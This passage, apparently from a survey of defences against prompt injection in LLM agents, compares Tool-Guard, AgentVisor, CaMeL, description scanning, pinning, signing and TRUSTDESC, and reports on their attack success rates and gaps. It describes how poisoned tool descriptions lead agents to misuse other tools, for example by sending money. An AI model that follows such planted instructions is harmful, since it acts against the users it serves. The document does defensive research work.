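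Ying and colleagues' own defence, AgentVisor, gives a second model the job of auditing each tool call before it runs. The auditor never sees the raw text that came from outside. It works from the system prompt, the user's request and a short structured record of earlier steps, and asks three questions about the proposed call:

- Does the system prompt allow this assistant to use this tool?
- Does the call serve the user's request?
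- Do the arguments match the people, accounts and limits the user specified?

If the answer to any of the questions is no, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another call. Ying and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.65%, with utility 1.45% lower than without a defence. The harness runs the second proposal without auditing it again, which is a gap in the design.

They did not test poisoned descriptions. The auditor might well catch the harmful call that such a description produces, since it compares the call with what the user asked for. But if the harness puts descriptions in the system prompt, and the auditor reads the whole system prompt as trusted, the payload reaches the auditor too.

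### Tool-Guard and isolated planning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, started with attacks in tool descriptions instead. (They are not the team behind ToolHijacker.) They poisoned the descriptions of nearly half the tools in each AgentDojo suite, choosing tools that agents rarely use, and tried to make GPT-4o misuse a different, more sensitive tool, for example to send money. They then tested five existing defences and their own, Tool-Guard, on 97 user tasks.

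| Defence | ASR: without / with defence (%) | Ordinary tasks completed: without / with defence (%) | User's tasks completed under attack: without / with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3 / 19.6 | 80.4 / 76.3 | 44.3 / 64.9 |
| Filtering the tools | 42.3 / 10.3 | 78.4 / 69.1 | 48.5 / 55.7 |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2 / 43.3 | 76.3 / 85.6 | 50.5 / 57.7 |
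| DRIFT | 20.6 / 24.7 | 76.3 / 68.0 | 54.6 / 44.3 |
| Progent | 32.0 / 19.6 | 73.2 / 43.3 | 48.5 / 13.4 |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3 / 2.1 | 76.3 / 72.2 | 54.6 / 58.8 |

An independent experiment with a different payload also found that repeating the request failed against instructions planted in tool descriptions. The filter did worse than in Arman and colleagues' test, and 18.8% of attacks in the banking suite still succeeded. With so many poisoned tools, at least one was more likely to get past the filter.

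DRIFT and Progent restrict which tool calls an agent may make, using rules that the system generates for the task. Shi and colleagues wrote extra poisoned text to mislead the component that generates the rules, which is why the undefended rates in those two rows differ from the rest. This made the test harder for these two defences than for the simpler ones. The result still shows that their design assumes trustworthy tool descriptions, since a model that relies on poisoned descriptions can write bad rules.

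Shi and colleagues conclude that defences against injected outputs transfer poorly to descriptions. This is fair for repeating the request and for DRIFT, but it understates the filter, which stopped three quarters of the attacks. They attribute the poor transfer to timing. A payload in an output arrives only after the agent has called a particular tool, while a poisoned description is in the model's context at every step, so a defence triggered by new data is not triggered by a description.

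Tool-Guard is designed to separate the poisoned description from the tool it targets. Suppose the user asks for last month's transactions, and the description of an unrelated currency converter leads the agent to propose a bank transfer. Before the transfer runs, a model checks whether the tool fits the user's task and whether the recipient and amount come from the request or from earlier results. The transfer fails this check, so Tool-Guard moves the transfer tool to a separate list of tools that other tools may have influenced.

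From then on it asks the planning model for the next step twice. If $\mathcal{K}_{\text{inf}}$ is the list of influenced tools, $\mathcal{K}_{\text{others}}$ is all the rest, $D(\cdot)$ is the set of descriptions for a list and $m_t$ is the state of the task at step $t$, the planner $\pi$ produces two proposals:

$$a_t^A \sim \pi(m_t, D(\mathcal{K}_{\text{inf}})), \qquad a_t^B \sim \pi(m_t, D(\mathcal{K}_{\text{others}}))$$

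In the first, the planner sees the transfer tool but not the currency converter's description, so it has no reason to send money. In the second, it sees the payload but has no transfer tool. Either answer can be that no listed tool is suitable. The transfer tool is still available if the user wants a transfer later.

The researchers removed parts of the defence to measure what each contributes. The checks alone brought the ASR down to the same 2.1%, but the agent then completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding isolation, which splits the tools, raised that to 72.2% and recovered most of the loss caused by the checks.

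With Tool-Guard, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0% and 2.1% on all five models tested, compared with 4.1% to 52.6% without it. GPT-4o was the only model that completed fewer ordinary tasks with Tool-Guard than without it. On GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long as no defence.

Three details in the paper give reason for caution about the 2.1%. The planning prompt printed in the appendix lists both groups of tools in one input and tells the model to choose from only one group. If the experiments used that prompt, the planner could still read the poisoned description beside the transfer tool. According to the paper, poisoned descriptions never enter the checks, but the printed template for the first check includes the description of the tool the agent wants to call. The second check looks for accounts that resemble an attacker's,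 but the attacker's account in the published example has a name that identifies it as one, and a realistic account number might be harder to spot.

Attacks that an automated system optimised against Tool-Guard succeeded in at most 2 of 97 tasks. This is a weak test of the defence, because it used GPT-4o-mini, against which the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time even without Tool-Guard.

Shi and colleagues also did not test payloads in tool outputs. The second check accepts any recipient or amount that appeared in an earlier tool result, because legitimate tasks often get those details from a bill or a message. It therefore relies on tool outputs, which most other defences were designed to treat as untrusted.

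### Planning before the agent reads anything untrusted

An agent can also decide what to do before it sees any outside data. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known design of this kind. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts values from emails, pages and other untrusted text, but it can't call tools. The harness labels every value with its source and checks a rule before each tool call.

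If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the unread mail, the plan is fixed before any message is opened. A message containing an instruction to send a copy elsewhere can't add that step to the plan. It could still corrupt a value, such as the colleague's address if the plan looks that up in the mail. The labels allow a rule to block private data from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted message.

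*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. Undefended GPT-4o completed about 76% in most of Shi and colleagues' runs, which suggests that CaMeL reduces task performance somewhat, although the set-ups differ. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose tiers, so that an agent could read a calendar after a basic check, ask the user before changing a shared file, and need stronger approval to send money or email. They did not test the tiers in CaMeL. They also note that running two models costs more than running one, and that someone has to write and maintain a rule for every tool, when a large company may have hundreds of tools.

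CaMeL assumes that the user's message is benign, so it offers no protection when a user unknowingly pastes in a payload. It also seems to assume that tool descriptions are honest, though neither account discusses them. The privileged model needs to know what the tools do before it can write a plan. If it learns this from the providers' descriptions, a poisoned description reaches the only model that the design fully trusts, and the separation that protects against malicious outputs doesn't by itself prevent this. Any step that the description added would then look like part of the user's plan. The rules might still block that step, but only if somebody had foreseen that use of the tool.

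### Harnesses that help by accident

In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli reported an attack success rate of 22.9% for harnesses with no deliberate defence. They read the code of the harnesses they tested and found none that checked tool descriptions for instructions or compared them with an earlier version. Three harnesses nevertheless differed from the other nine.

| Harness | ASR (%) | Likely reason |
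|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6 | Rarely completed calls that sent data out |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6 | Rejected tools whose name another server already used |
| Nine others | 23.4–26.1 | |
| smolagents | 34.4 | Presents tools to the model as program code |

Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate tool names blocked 250 runs before the model read anything. These runs came from 14 scenarios in which the malicious server had reused a legitimate tool's name. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 out of 492, or 25%, the same as that of the other systems tested. The rule is worth having because it has almost no downside, but it protects only against attackers who need the duplicate name.

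Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 just because its 4.6% looks like the best result of any harness. The models still proposed the harmful calls, which would have run if the tools had been connected in a different way. The researchers also didn't measure performance on ordinary tasks, so AG2 may have failed at legitimate outgoing calls just as often as at harmful ones.

### Scanning, pinning and signing

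Shaikh and Montaruli built the kind of scanner that security guides recommend and ran it on their own attacks. It flags descriptions that contain instruction-like patterns, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The instruction patterns accounted for every correct detection. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a related tool instead. Cross-tool attacks rely on the same kind of sentence. Some of the missed attacks weren't in a description, and others used wording that the rules didn't cover.

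Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report a far better result for a similar scanner at a small company. It caught all 20 poisoned tools they planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. But they wrote both the scanner and the attacks, and they acknowledge that a payload in plain language could get past it. The 44% is a better guide to how a scanner performs on attacks from many sources.

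Their system also pins descriptions. It stores a hash of each approved tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes, and reports any later difference. Clever wording can't defeat pinning because it doesn't depend on judging what a description means. Pinning would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. As Alfred and Bob point out, it does nothing about a description that was malicious when the user approved it, because the system records the poisoned version as the good one. Their scan runs once a day and sends an alert without blocking the server, so a changed description could influence an agent for most of a day. A harness could prevent this by comparing hashes each time it loaded the tools and withholding any that had changed.

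A provider's cryptographic signature proves who published a tool description and that nobody has altered it since, so a company could accept tools only from providers it knows. But an attacker who runs a server can also sign a poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend both signing and pinning, though they tested neither.

Nobody has agreed to do this work by default. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers replied that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the harness Haystack, replied that users are expected to connect only servers they trust, and deepset promised to make this clearer in its documentation. For descriptions that change after approval, the maintainers of the MCP software kit pointed to the application's review of tool calls,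 which failed in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### Descriptions written from the tool's code

A client could also discard the provider's description and write its own. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. It finds the code that a tool actually uses and has a language model describe it. It then gives an agent small tasks that test the description's claims, and deletes any claim that fails. Because a dishonest provider could hide persuasive text in the code, the system first removes programmers' comments and promotional words and shortens long names.

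Agents completed 87.7% of 208 tasks with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the originals. This is therefore a rare defence that may improve utility, mainly because the original descriptions were often poor. For example, 7 of the 52 tools had no explanation of their arguments. The cheapest commercial model tested wrote a description in 26 seconds for about 1.3 cents.

The method also addresses false and inflated claims, which instruction detectors miss. When Ye and colleagues paired a working tool with a copy that lacked one feature, agents chose the copy only 18.8% of the time. That rose to 41.6%, not far below the 50% expected by chance, when the copy lacked only its security checks.

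The direct evidence on attacks is more limited. Ye and colleagues took seven published examples of poisoned descriptions and confirmed that the malicious or misleading wording was absent from the new versions, but they didn't measure an ASR. In a separate test, an automated attacker renamed parts of a tool's code over 15 rounds to make agents more likely to choose it. Agents chose that tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers stress that the rate showed no upward trend, but an attacker needs only one good version to publish. The 67.4% may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 15 results.

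The approach needs the tool's source code, which excludes tools that run on someone else's server. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 MCP servers and had to drop eight because they were remote or needed a paid account. The approach also assumes that the code isn't malicious, which they justify by arguing that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools. The postmark-mcp package and the password-stealing skills on ClawHub are counterexamples, so a client would need ordinary malware checks as well.

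### What a defence costs when nobody is attacking

A defence imposes its cost on every task, while its benefit appears only when there is an attack. Let $q$ be the share of tasks in which the agent meets a payload, $\Delta A$ the drop in ASR, $\Delta U$ the drop in ordinary tasks completed, $h$ the harm from a successful attack and $v$ the value of a completed task. If attacks are rare, the defence is worth having when

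$$q \cdot \Delta A \cdot h > \Delta U \cdot v$$

Filtering the tools in Arman and colleagues' test lowered the description ASR by 51.1 points and utility by 37.5 points. If one task in a thousand involved a poisoned description, filtering would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 730 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Tool-Guard on GPT-4o lowered the ASR by 41.2 points and utility by 4.1, which lowers the threshold to about 100 times. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the prevalence is invented and the two experiments used different models and payloads. The harm from an attack could easily exceed either threshold if the agent can empty a bank account, but not if it can only look up train times.

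The inequality leaves out delay, which may matter more to users than a few failed tasks. It also assumes that attacks don't change utility. With Progent, GPT-4o completed only 13.4% of the user's tasks when tool descriptions were poisoned, so an attacker who stole nothing could still have stopped the agent from working.

### Better-trained models or tighter permissions

Researchers disagree about whether training models to rank their sources can be enough to stop these attacks, or whether the surrounding system has to limit what a model can do when it follows a planted instruction.

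Shaikh and Montaruli's results support training as a defence, since the newest Claude models resisted almost every attack without any deliberate help from the harness. A well-trained model needs no rule for each tool and doesn't have to give up useful ones. If it learned to distinguish text by who wrote it, it would also be protected on every surface. Training doesn't automatically achieve this, as GPT-5.4 resisted payloads in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions. Claude Fable 5 also had some help from the provider's content filter, which blocked the request in 68 further runs before the model produced any output. Those runs are excluded from its attack success rate.

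The argument for permissions is that the architecture of language models doesn't separate instructions from data. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing agents in healthcare, therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature and not a fixable bug. On this view, training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions but can't rule it out, and no provider guarantees that a model's next version will resist them as well as the last. So the argument favours permissions that the harness enforces, because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

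In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. A clinic's assistant may send test results to a specialist who is treating the patient, but not to the patient's employer. They argue that an attacker can always try to make a forbidden flow look permitted, for instance by posing as the specialist. If the defender tightens the norms to prevent this, some real specialists won't get the results. Separating data from instructions doesn't help, because the attacker's message may contain no instruction, just a false account of who is asking.

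The argument applies to permission systems as well as models, whenever the rule has exceptions that depend on context. It shows that no such defence can be perfect without blocking legitimate work, but not that the error rate has to be high. It doesn't cover rules with no exceptions.

Many published defences, including some that did well against fixed payloads, have failed against attackers who adapted to them. OpenAI's concession in December 2025 and Anthropic's use of classifiers around its models suggest that developers mostly accept this. Shi and colleagues argue in defence of Tool-Guard that a payload explicit enough to steer the agent is easier to detect, while a subtle one steers it less. Their tests are consistent with this argument but are too small and too easy to settle the question.

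Training lowers the chance that an agent obeys a payload, and permissions limit the damage if it does, so a developer gains from having both. Repeating the request, marking outputs and pinning descriptions each protect the surface they were designed for, but permissions on actions can protect several at once. A harness that refuses to pay any account the user hasn't approved will refuse whether the instruction came from an email, a skill or a tool's description. However, the user has to approve each new account and look carefully at each approval request.
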